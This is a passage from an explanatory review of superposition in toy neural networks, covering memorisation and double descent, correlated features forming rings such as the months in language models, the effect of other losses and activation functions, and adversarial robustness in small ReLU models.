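Here ĥ_i is h_i rescaled to length 1. The calculation is the same as for a polygon of features, so each of T examples in a regular polygon (with at least three corners) gets 2/T of a dimension.

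The measured values followed 2/T in the small datasets, where the features' own dimensionalities were low. In the large datasets, five features had high values and everything else had low ones. The five high values were noticeably below 0.4, the value for an exact pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of small arrows that add to the denominator. Their explanation is plausible because even very short arrows could have this effect. If each were 1% as long as the pentagon's arrows and they pointed in all directions, D_i would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

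### The middle range

Memorising the examples exactly gets harder as the dataset grows. The hidden vectors need a length that grows roughly in proportion to T and reaches 6.8 at T = 30. Their actual lengths peaked around T = 30 and fell rapidly in the middle range, so the larger polygons were presumably imperfect. The examples also stop being perpendicular. At T = 700, roughly where the middle range begins, each example shares a feature with about seven others.

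In this range the loss on new inputs rose before it fell again. Researchers call this double descent, and it means that, surprisingly, more data can make a network worse. To check that the rise wasn't peculiar to one dataset, Henighan and colleagues averaged the results of four networks for each T, each trained on a different random dataset.

The rise was real but small. Every input has a squared length of 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1. At the peak, the loss was about 1.01. The networks that learned features had losses barely below 1, since perfectly reproducing five of the 10,000 features lowers the loss by only 0.0005.

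Double descent often comes from errors in the training labels, but this network is trained to reproduce its own input, so it has no separate labels. Henighan and colleagues argue that the compression acts as the noise, because two numbers can't hold 10,000 features. The geometry suggests how this increases the error on new inputs. With five training examples, a new input usually shares no features with any of them, so it lands near the centre of the polygon and the network outputs almost nothing. With 700 examples, a new input shares features with several of them and can make the network output parts of what it has memorised.

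In networks with four hidden numbers, longer training made the rise larger, and strong weight decay removed it.

Language models show a similar rise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random data and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on text, double descent began once the dataset held more information than the model could store. This suggests that the middle range starts when a model can no longer store all its training data, but we can't tell from this result how much data the toy network needs before it learns features.

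### How often a feature has to appear

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment in a comment that Henighan and colleagues published with their paper. He found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle range begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| Features appear | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
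| Highest loss on new inputs | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Jermyn got the same differences in repeated runs and could not find their cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed between the two experiments. The three regimes therefore look reliable, but the exact thresholds do not.

Jermyn then tested two explanations for when networks learn features. The first was that weight decay keeps the hidden vectors too short to hold a large polygon of examples. If so, stronger weight decay should let networks learn features from smaller datasets, but changing the weight decay made no difference. The second was that each feature has to occur several times, in different combinations, before the network can tell it apart from the features that occur with it. This fitted much better, since networks trained at very different sparsities learned features once each feature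 had occurred roughly ten times.

The figure of ten is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the main experiments a feature occurs once in 1,000 inputs, so the thresholds of 5,000 and 20,000 correspond to five and twenty appearances. Jermyn also found that the rule worked less well with more hidden dimensions, and suspected that it was incomplete.

Hobbhahn (2023), in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, used 1,000 features, each active with probability 0.01, and found the transition at datasets a tenth the size. This is what the rule predicts, since each feature occurs ten times as often. But Hobbhahn also changed the number of features by a factor of ten, so the threshold could equally depend on that number.

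### Repeated examples

Real datasets often contain duplicates, and Jermyn also tested their effect. Repeating an example two or three times in a large dataset changed little. But when one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network placed it at a corner of the pentagon, alongside four ordinary features, and the fifth feature disappeared. Each additional repeated example displaced another feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no features.

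A rough calculation by Jermyn shows why a few copies are enough. Since every input has a squared length of 1, the whole dataset has a total of T, and each feature accounts for T/n of it on average. An example repeated R times accounts for R. If an example and a feature take up the same room in the hidden layer, storing the example saves more when

R > T/n

The dataset of 30,000 has a T/n of 3, which fits the finding that two or three copies had little effect and five were enough. Results across many runs were noisy, but the boundary lay near 0.4 T/n when T/n was large. When T/n was low, the networks needed more than T/n copies.

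Some networks near the boundary memorised an example and later dropped it. Conversely, some networks in the middle range, trained without any duplicates, briefly learned features but lost them by the end of training. The plot can therefore depend on when training stops.

Image generators can also learn a mixture of memorised examples and general structure. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small ReLU network that removes noise from images. The network stored the faces themselves in its weights when trained on five faces, but stored statistics of faces in general when trained on 10,000. The paper's theory predicts that the same network will generalise on kinds of image that are plentiful in the training data and memorise kinds that are scarce. The memorising network has at least as many hidden units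 as examples, so each example can have its own unit and no polygon is needed.

### Why both plots are needed

A pentagon of hidden positions may come from five memorised examples or from a large dataset whose examples lie along five feature arrows. The columns of W can be used to distinguish the two cases, because five of them stand out and form a pentagon themselves only in the second case.

The feature plot can also mislead by itself. In it, a network that has memorised its data perfectly looks as if it has learned nothing regular. If a repeated example has displaced one feature, the plot should show four long arrows and a gap, with about ten short arrows pointing into the gap. The short arrows look like clutter unless one also plots the example's hidden position, which is at the missing corner.

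Some regular shapes in feature plots come from the random starting weights. In a related network with separate input and output weights, Hobbhahn saw arrows form a rectangle around the origin when the dataset was small. These arrows belonged to features that never occurred in the data, so training had not moved them. The starting weights came from a uniform distribution, which fills a rectangle in the plane. When Hobbhahn switched to a Gaussian distribution, the rectangle became a circle.

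Whether a polygon of examples is a mistake depends on the data. In an online discussion of the paper by Henighan and colleagues, one reader objected that T perpendicular examples are as consistent with a world that has T features as with one that has 10,000. Christopher Olah, a co-author, replied that in this experiment only the networks with the real features beat chance on new inputs. He agreed that the broader point depends on natural data, which he expects to have many very sparse features.

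Examples have one practical advantage over features, which is that researchers always know what they are, even in networks whose features are unknown. Olah used this to look for memorised images in a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. An image may activate several features at once, so Olah looked for the direction v in which it stands out most:

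D*_i = max over v of (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)²

These values add up to at most the number of hidden units, so their average here is at most 0.0085. A few images, mostly odd-looking digits, scored almost 100 times as high as typical ones. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised the high-scoring images, but called the evidence far from conclusive. An odd digit could also score high because its hidden vector is unusual, even if the network stored nothing specific about it.

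## What if features tend to occur together?

The features so far have mostly been independent, so one feature's activity gave no information about the others. Real features are rarely independent. A page that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, and a photograph with fur probably also has ears and eyes. These correlations affect which arrows are next to each other and can make interference useful.

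### Features that always or never occur together

Elhage and colleagues studied the two extremes, features that always occur together and features that never do. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero, and the active ones take independent values between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, the draw decides whether the set is active, and if it is, only one randomly chosen feature gets a value.

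Whether features occur together matters even in the smallest network, which has two features and one hidden number. The table gives the expected loss when the features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 0.1.

| Arrangement | Independent | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 0.0033 | 0.0333 | 0 |
| Drop one feature | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
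| Both arrows the same way, length 0.71 | 0.0308 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |

An opposite pair fails only when both features are active. If they are never active together, the pair works perfectly at any value of p. If they are always active together, the pair fails whenever they are active, and it is better to drop one of them.

When two features always occur together, McGrath's "confused" arrangement is the best of the three. Both arrows point the same way, and the network returns the average of the two features for each. Principal component analysis would do the same. Elhage and colleagues describe this as keeping the principal component (a + b)/√2 of two features a and b and ignoring (a − b)/√2. At p = 0.1, the component kept accounts for 86% of the pair's variance.

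With two hidden numbers, the features can be arranged in more ways. Elhage and colleagues trained a number of small networks on data with correlated or anticorrelated features. They found that correlated features go at right angles if there is room. If there isn't, the features go as close together as possible, because positive interference between them does less harm than negative interference. If there is even less room, they merge into their principal component. Anticorrelated features tend to interfere with each other, and especially to point in opposite directions.

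The losses derived for opposite pairs explain the first preference. Take four features in two correlated pairs, A and B, and two hidden numbers.

- If the partners are at right angles, each feature lies opposite one from the other pair. Collisions happen only when both pairs are active, and the loss is 2p²/3.
- If the partners lie opposite each other, they collide whenever they are active, and the loss is 2p/3.
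- If each pair merges and gets a dimension to itself, the loss is p/6.

At p = 0.1 these come to 0.007, 0.067 and 0.017, so right angles have by far the lowest loss. But above p = 0.25, merging has a lower loss than right angles because both pairs are active together too often. The octahedron that Elhage and colleagues followed through training has the same arrangement in three dimensions, since each of its opposite pairs joins features from different correlated sets.

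### Three pairs in a plane

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of correlated features and varied how often the features were active. In two dimensions, six features can't each be at right angles to their partner and also avoid interfering with the others. When the features were very sparse, their arrows formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became active more often, the two arrows in each pair gradually collapsed into their principal component, and with very dense features the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis.

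Partners sit side by side in the hexagon because this keeps the error small when both are active. Suppose the arrows have length 1, the biases are zero, and both partners are fully active. If they are 60° apart, their outputs are both 1.5 and all the others are zero. The only error is that these two outputs are too high, which shorter arrows would correct. Partners 120° apart would also activate the feature between them, and opposite partners would cancel each other out.

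Merging works better when features are dense, because several pairs are then often active at once. Four active features in a hexagon interfere badly, whereas merging the pairs leaves only three directions to fit into the plane. However, the network can then no longer tell how strongly each feature in a pair is active. Elhage and colleagues see the two strategies as complementary, with stronger correlation favouring principal components and greater sparsity favouring superposition.

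Correlated features also tend to be at right angles to each other in larger networks. When Elhage and colleagues trained a larger network on two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. They call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks had the same structure, a researcher could select inputs of one kind, such as pictures of animals, and analyse the network's response to them almost as though there were no superposition.

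Language models don't fit this picture well, because their related features often cluster together.

### Interference that helps

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the order of the days is the interesting part. Packing arrows to minimize interference doesn't explain why Tuesday is next to Wednesday.

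*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It splits each output into the feature's own signal, ‖W_i‖² x_i, and the interference from other active features. When features are sparse and independent, the interference is noise that the ReLU and a negative bias have to remove, but when features are correlated, it can supply part of the correct output. Suppose two features always have the same value x and their arrows point the same way, each with length 1/√2 (about 0.71). The squared length is 0.5, so each feature's own signal supplies only half of x. Its partner supplies the other half as interference, which makes the output exactly x.

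Prieto and colleagues extend this to any number of features, using the linear network. Its best WᵀW projects the data onto the first m principal components. If x_i is measured from its average and ε_i is the remaining error, the interference equals

(1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − ε_i

If the data vary in only m directions, ε_i is zero and the interference equals the part of x_i missing from the signal. Real data vary in more than m directions, but a few directions usually account for most of the variance, so the error can still be small.

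This solution also needs much smaller weights. To filter out interference, a network needs an arrow of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about n. In a projection they add up to only m, so weight decay favours the projection. Prieto and colleagues call the result linear superposition, meaning the arrows overlap but a decoder without a ReLU can still recover the features.

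The first test of this idea used twelve artificial features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. Each input has a random position on the circle, and features closer to that position are more likely to be active. With the published settings, about four features are active in an average input, so these data are much denser than the data that produced pentagons.

| Hidden numbers m | Linear network | ReLU network |
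|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Circle | Circle |
| 6 to 10 | First m principal components | Opposite pairs |
| 12 | Every feature has its own dimension | Every feature has its own dimension |

The switch at six makes sense because six dimensions are just enough for six opposite pairs. Features half a circle apart, like January and July, are well suited to these pairs because they are active together in only about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if they were independent. But the change may begin slightly before six, since an appendix describes the two networks' overlap matrices as similar only for m = 2 and m = 3.

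The arrows in the circle at m = 2 are much shorter than those in a polygon of packed features, although the two plots look alike. In the linear network, each arrow has a squared length of 2/12, compared with about 1.07 in the twelve-arrow polygon of Chen and colleagues. A feature's own input in the linear network therefore supplies only a sixth of its output, and its neighbours supply most of the rest.

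### Months in Wikipedia

To see whether this happens with real correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the same network on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. They used the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for each of these words that appears there and a 0 for the rest. This is called a bag of words because it ignores word order. The correlations are realistic, and the features are still known because each one is a word.

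Months that are close in the calendar appear together more often in these data. January, for example, occurs with February and December more often than with August. When Prieto and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the twelve month features in the data, they got a circle in calendar order. They then trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden numbers and plotted the months' arrows in the same way, and again got a circle. (This plot is a flattened view of arrows in many dimensions, and in a third component the months also undulate.)

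No two months had perpendicular feature directions, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. This is good evidence that the months are in linear superposition, even though the network has a ReLU.

Seasonal words line up with their months, so December helps reconstruct Christmas. If Christmas is the only word in the input, its output is about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contain the word, interference from other words improves the result. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to Christmas almost cancel, so a passage that only lists the months does not activate the Christmas output.

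Words related to the Beatles are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions, and the network reconstructs them very poorly in isolation. In context, it explains more than half of their variance, because related words add to their outputs. The ReLU still matters, because together with a negative bias it keeps the output for "Beatles" down when the same context appears without that word.

This structure is easier to see when the hidden layer is small. With 200 hidden numbers, the words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or verbs. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both results fit the theory, because a small hidden layer and weight decay each favour shared directions.

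How often features occur also affects their arrangement. As the hidden layer grew, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another and no longer formed a ring, while the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order. The months probably got their own dimensions sooner because they occur more often.

Even in this network, only a minority of words were in linear superposition. With 800 hidden numbers and a threshold of half the variance explained, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, met neither definition. Words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still clustered by meaning, so an orderly plot doesn't show that the network can recover the features in it.

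### Packing or data?

A ring in a plot can therefore come from packing or from the data. Packing explains the even spacing in a polygon of independent, interchangeable features, where any order is equally good, while the order in a ring of months comes from the data and has a meaning. Three tests can distinguish these two causes.

| Test | Polygon of independent features | Ring from co-occurrence |
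|---|---|---|
| Compare neighbours with the data | Neighbours co-occur no more than others | Neighbours co-occur most |
| Shuffle the data to break correlations | Polygon remains possible | Order disappears |
| Retrain from new starting weights | Order changes | Order stays the same |

The first test is the easiest, but it means little for small figures. Ignoring rotations and reflections, k features can be arranged around a ring in (k − 1)!/2 orders. A pentagon has only 12, so an order that looks meaningful can easily arise by chance. The days of the week have 360 possible orders and the months have about 20 million, so finding the months in calendar order is very strong evidence that something other than packing determined their order.

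Which features to expect as neighbours also depends on the network. Correlated features are neighbours in a circle of months, but in the network with six hidden dimensions the natural partners are features that almost never occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' hexagon of three pairs, packing and correlation both affect the layout, because each feature must be next to its partner but the pairs can go in any order.

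The second test is to shuffle each feature's values across the inputs, separately from the other features. This keeps every feature as common as before but makes the features independent. Breaking only the links between the features in the ring isn't enough, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found with word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

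Karkada and colleagues proved that months form a circle if their co-occurrence depends only on how many months lie between them. The principal components are then waves around the year, and the slowest wave consists of a cosine and a sine, which together trace a circle. But when they deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, the embeddings still placed the months on a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of that plot. The word is ambiguous without context.)

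Other seasonal words had preserved the ring. For instance, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So a ring may still come from the data even if it remains after the direct links between its members are removed.

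Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the third test on a related network in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained linear classifiers to identify the largest of several inputs after compressing them. For each kind of data, they compared the angles between feature arrows in 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds. The arrangement varied widely from seed to seed with independent features, varied less with correlated pairs, and was nearly identical every time with cyclic correlations.

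Paired correlations fixed only the right angle between partners, while cyclic correlations fixed the order of all the features. Stevinson and colleagues also made small changes to the input that would fool one network and tried them on another. These worked 98% of the time with cyclic data and 5% with independent features, which confirms that the networks trained on cyclic data had learned nearly the same arrangement. Their classifier has a different loss from the toy model and no ReLU at the output, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the toy model.

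A stable, meaningful ring can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, so the count starts again at zero after 112. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the dataset, so no numbers were correlated, but the learned vectors still contained circles. The network used the sines and cosines of the numbers to calculate the answer. When the researchers kept only the directions that carried these values, accuracy was 94%. When they removed those directions, it fell to 3%.

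They describe such a network as coding a value, like an angle, whereas the months in the bag-of-words network code whether a word is present. Telling the two apart requires looking at the correlations in the data and at how the network uses the ring.

### Rings in language models

Language models are harder to test because retraining one is expensive and shuffled text would no longer be language. Most of the evidence for a statistical origin is therefore indirect. Karkada and colleagues found that the curves predicted from co-occurrence closely matched the arrangement of the months in a large language model. Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to list the words that had appeared so far, and found the months in a ring there too.

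Whether the models use their rings is in dispute. Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They changed only the part of the hidden state that held the circle, so that it indicated another day, and replaced the rest with an average. In early layers, this had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the whole layer. They concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, use these exact circles for modular arithmetic. (GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so a ring doesn't guarantee the ability.)

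In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. The sum forms around layer 18, but they found no reliable circle of months before layer 22 at the position where the model gives its answer.

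The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Changing the circle for the input month changes which month the model adds to, whether the model then rotates the circle or does a sum. Engels and colleagues' interventions show that the circle carries the identity of the month or day, and Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that the addition happens elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about what lies between the points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's hidden state slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather had similar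 effects.

Gupta and colleagues then pushed the hidden state up to halfway along the ring towards the next or previous day. This changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, too, the days formed seven separate clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words.

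Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better understood as seven separate states than as a continuous circle, though they don't consider its shape spurious. This is consistent with the ring coming from co-occurrence, since the day names would have a natural order but no word falls between Monday and Tuesday. It also supports Prieto and colleagues' view that a ring can consist of ordinary one-dimensional features, whereas Engels and colleagues treat the whole circle as a single two-dimensional feature. However, weekdays are an easy case for Prieto and colleagues' view, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous property such as colour would behave the same way.

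## Do other losses and activation functions give the same shapes?

Nearly all the figures so far come from networks that use squared error on every output, a ReLU on the outputs and no activation function on the hidden layer. Changing these choices can remove the limit on the number of arrows, the preference for opposite pairs or the freedom to rotate the plot.

### Scoring only one feature

Ordinary squared error penalises a network for failing to return an active feature and also for activating the outputs of inactive ones. Suppose instead that every training input has one target feature t, with a value between 0 and 1, and that the loss is only

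(x_t − x'_t)²

False activations of the other outputs no longer add to the loss. If the target is the only active feature, a network without a ReLU returns it perfectly as long as its arrow has length 1. The arrows' directions don't matter, so they could all point the same way.

Directions start to matter when other features are active too. In one example, a model has 100 features, two hidden numbers and no ReLU, and each non-target feature is active with probability 0.95 at a value of at most 0.1. These small values add noise to the target's output. When the target is a dropped feature, the loss is 0.083, the variance of the feature's value. With 100 evenly spaced arrows of the best length, the loss is 0.029. Each additional arrow lowers the total loss, so the limit of about seven arrows no longer applies.

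A network trained with these settings gave all 100 features an arrow, but only 31 features had the largest output when active alone. Evenly spaced arrows would be 3.6° apart, so a neighbour only 0.2% longer than the active feature's arrow would have the larger output.

The loss does not favour even spacing. If the biases remove the average interference, the remaining noise depends on the sum of the squared dot products between the target's arrow and the others. This sum is 49 for 100 evenly spaced unit arrows. It is also 49 if fifty arrows share one direction and the other fifty share a perpendicular one, so the loss is the same even though the network cannot tell apart features that share a direction. The spread of arrows in the trained network therefore probably depends heavily on its random starting weights.

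This supports the main objection to the experiment, that ignoring false activations makes the task too easy. Storing features is useful only if the network can read them back without much error, and here it can do that only if something else has already identified the target. If 100 features were stored as evenly spaced unit arrows and one were fully active, ordinary squared error would total 49 across the other outputs, compared with 1 for dropping the feature.

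One reply is that real networks may have some effective way of handling heavy interference that the toy model lacks, which is possible but untested here. The other is that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, also uses only the probability of the correct answer. But that probability depends on all the other outputs, so false activations do matter.

### Classifiers

A classifier gives each class k a score w_k · h, where w_k is the class's vector and h is the hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

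Only differences between scores affect these probabilities. If a wrong class scores 5 and the correct one scores 15, the wrong class adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas under squared error an output of 5 instead of 0 would be a large error. Each input also belongs to a single class, so the collisions that limit the size of a polygon never happen.

Many classes can fit around a circle because each has the highest score when h points along its own vector. Adding classes reduces the gap between that score and those of the neighbouring classes, but a longer h increases it. If the class vectors are evenly spaced and have length 1, h must have length 2.9 to give the correct class a probability of 90% with four classes, 15 with ten and about 1,500 with a hundred.

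*L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) describes a network that classifies handwritten digits and has only two units in its last hidden layer. The digits formed ten lobes around the origin, and the network classified 98.88% of 10,000 test images correctly. Some hidden vectors were as long as 150, because when an image is classified correctly, a longer vector raises the probability assigned to the correct digit. A second version of the network rescaled every hidden vector to the same length before classifying it. The lobes became narrower and accuracy rose to 99.05%, or 17 fewer errors. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (2021) shows the same kind of plot at several stages of training, with the digits gradually separating by direction.

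Two hidden numbers are enough to rank the correct class first, but they can't produce every ranking of the classes. Grivas and colleagues show that with four classes and no biases, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. With ten classes, the same geometry allows at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings. If the second and third choices also matter, the model is much more constrained than the ten lobes suggest.

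For the same reason, it matters which classes are neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained an image classifier with two hidden numbers on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement is a square, so each class has two neighbours and one opposite. Cats and dogs were neighbours in all five training runs. This is weak evidence by itself, because they are neighbours in two of the three possible arrangements, so five out of five would happen by chance 13% of the time.

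Their second test is more convincing. They fixed the class vectors in each of the three arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% in the other two arrangements. When cats and dogs are neighbours, an image that could show either animal can lie between them without entering the region of another class. In the ReLU output model, features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Here all four classes are mutually exclusive, so their order has to come from how similar the images are.

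### Squaring the hidden numbers

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, changed the activation function, but they also changed the task. Their network has to compute a single number, the sum of v_i x_i² over all features, where v_i is the importance of feature i. It squares each hidden number, adds the squares together and adds a constant, so its output is ‖Wx‖² + b. The features can be negative and have mean 0 and variance 1. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

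(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which grows as features become sparser. The first sum penalises a network for not representing features properly, and the second penalises interference. Greater sparsity reduces the relative weight of the interference term, so superposition can lower the loss even without a ReLU. The linear network's loss has the same two parts, but sparsity doesn't affect their relative weight.

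However, the interference is squared, so its sign makes no difference. With two equally important features and one hidden number, arrows pointing in opposite directions have the same loss as arrows pointing in the same direction. Both arrangements are better than dropping a feature when κ is above 3. If active features take values spread evenly around zero, κ is 1.8/p, so both are better when p is below 0.6. In the ReLU output model, where the sign of the interference is crucial, the threshold for an opposite pair is almost the same, at p = 4/7.

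Scherlis and colleagues treat the dimensions as a budget. A feature's share of it, its capacity C_i, is the feature dimensionality D_i under another name. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature that would benefit more than this even at capacity 1 gets its own dimension, and one that would benefit less even at capacity 0 gets nothing. In the squaring network, the benefit of extra capacity is

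2‖W_i‖⁴ / C_i²

The benefit depends only on the feature's own length and capacity, so when the benefits are equal, the ratio of squared length to capacity is the same for every shared feature.

This ratio determines how the arrows group together. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, the arrows fall into perpendicular blocks that don't interfere with each other. Within each block, squared length is proportional to capacity. A square consists of two blocks, while a pentagon is a single block.

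Separate blocks can have different ratios of squared length to capacity, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number. The squaring network needs only one ratio, so it gains nothing from separate blocks and puts all its shared features in one large block. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the ReLU output model forms many small blocks because it benefits from more freedom in its arrow lengths. The ReLU's tolerance of negative interference probably matters too, and small blocks limit how many features can interfere with each other at once.

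A plot of the squaring network in the plane may therefore show no regular figure. As in the linear network, a pentagon has no advantage over a triangle combined with two perpendicular arrows. Once κ is above 3, equally important features all get the same share of the dimensions, however many there are, so five is not a special number either.

Scherlis and colleagues also compared the two models in experiments with six features and three hidden numbers. They varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of one of them. In the ReLU output model, that feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of settings, which indicates opposite pairs. In their own model, it changed smoothly from 0 to 1 when features were sparse. Their model showed the same general pattern when they replaced squaring with a ReLU or a GeLU, a smoother relative of the ReLU. This suggests that the change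 of task, from returning every feature to computing one total, matters more than the activation function.

### A ReLU on the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues also tested a network with a second ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With two hidden numbers, the hidden state now always lies in the upper right quarter of the plane. A column of W is no longer exactly what a feature adds to the hidden layer, because the ReLU sets the column's negative entries to zero. The network still uses those entries when it reads the features back.

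Rotating the arrows now changes the network. With zero biases, the network perfectly returns two features with arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the arrows by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which have the same overlap matrix. But when feature 2 is active alone, the ReLU changes the −0.71 to 0, leaving the hidden state (0, 0.71). Both outputs are then 0.5, so they don't show which feature was active.

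The arrangements that worked best before also fail. In any regular pentagon centred on the origin, at least one arrow lies in or near the quadrant where both coordinates are negative, so the ReLU removes all or most of it. In an opposite pair along the horizontal axis, the ReLU removes one feature completely.

With zero biases, two hidden ReLU neurons can represent only two features without error, even if only one feature is active at a time. The hidden states all lie in one quarter of the plane, so among any three, one lies between the other two. To avoid error, the output for the middle state's feature must be zero or negative before the output ReLU at both outer states. It is then also zero or negative at the middle state, so the network cannot return that feature. Without the hidden ReLU, the network can represent four features perfectly under the same conditions by arranging them in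 a square.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind with ten features and five neurons. They call a hidden number a "neuron" when something in the design, such as a ReLU, makes the axes special. With dense features, individual neurons responded to single features. As the features became sparser, more neurons responded to several features, and some networks had both kinds of neuron. In a plot of such a network, an arrow along the horizontal axis means one particular neuron represents the feature. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes a similar network with a ReLU only on the hidden layer, and treats its weights as a direct map from features to neurons.

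The alignment in this experiment is somewhat artificial, because a network that only has to copy its input gets no benefit from a hidden ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found that if the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect. Without biases, a network with enough features can reproduce their effect by averaging over many inputs.

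Toy Models of Superposition trained a network to compute the absolute value of every feature, a task that needs the ReLU. The simplest solution uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, the network dedicated neurons to single features when features were dense and used superposition when they were sparse.

This network stores features with one set of weights and reads them back with another, so neither set alone fully describes it. In one trained network, a neuron stored two features with weights of size 2 and ½ and read them back with weights of size ½ and 2. Ignoring signs, feature 1 at full strength produces 1 at its own output and 4 at feature 2's output. Feature 2 at full strength produces 1 at its own output and only ¼ at feature 1's. Another neuron strongly suppresses feature 2's output whenever feature 1 would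 activate it. This turns a large positive error into a negative one, which the output ReLU removes. A symmetrical plot of opposite arrows could not show this arrangement.

### Training against attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause a large error. Superposition makes these attacks easier, because an attacker can change one output by adding small amounts of all the features that interfere with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in ReLU output models with 100 features and 20 hidden numbers, using attacks a tenth as large as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dropped where opposite pairs formed.

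The overlap matrix gives part of the reason. The most effective small attack on output i is proportional to row i of the matrix, and its effect is proportional to the length of that row. The row has length 1 for a feature with its own dimension and an arrow of length 1. Its length is 1.41 for a feature in an opposite pair, 2.17 in the exact pentagon and 3.02 in the exact hexagon. So pairs are harder to attack than more crowded figures, but this doesn't explain why vulnerability fell when the pairs formed.

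Gorton and Lewis then trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had less superposition than ordinary ones, but graphs of which features interfered looked very similar for both. The networks trained on the mixture were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are easier to attack than others, even when they hold the same number of features.

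In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training made networks of the same size drop more features at all four sparsity levels tested. The dropped features had higher total interference than the kept ones. The kept features' dot products with the other arrows added up to nearly −1, which Elimadi takes as a sign of opposite pairs.

But triangles, pentagons and all other regular polygons also give a total of −1, so that total does not identify opposite pairs. Whenever unit arrows add up to zero, as they do in a regular polygon, each arrow's dot products with all the arrows, including itself, also add up to zero. Its dot product with itself is 1, so the others must add up to −1. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when its arrow is shorter than 0.01 and then rescales the arrows to length 1. The direction of such a short arrow may mean nothing, which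 makes the totals for dropped features even harder to interpret.

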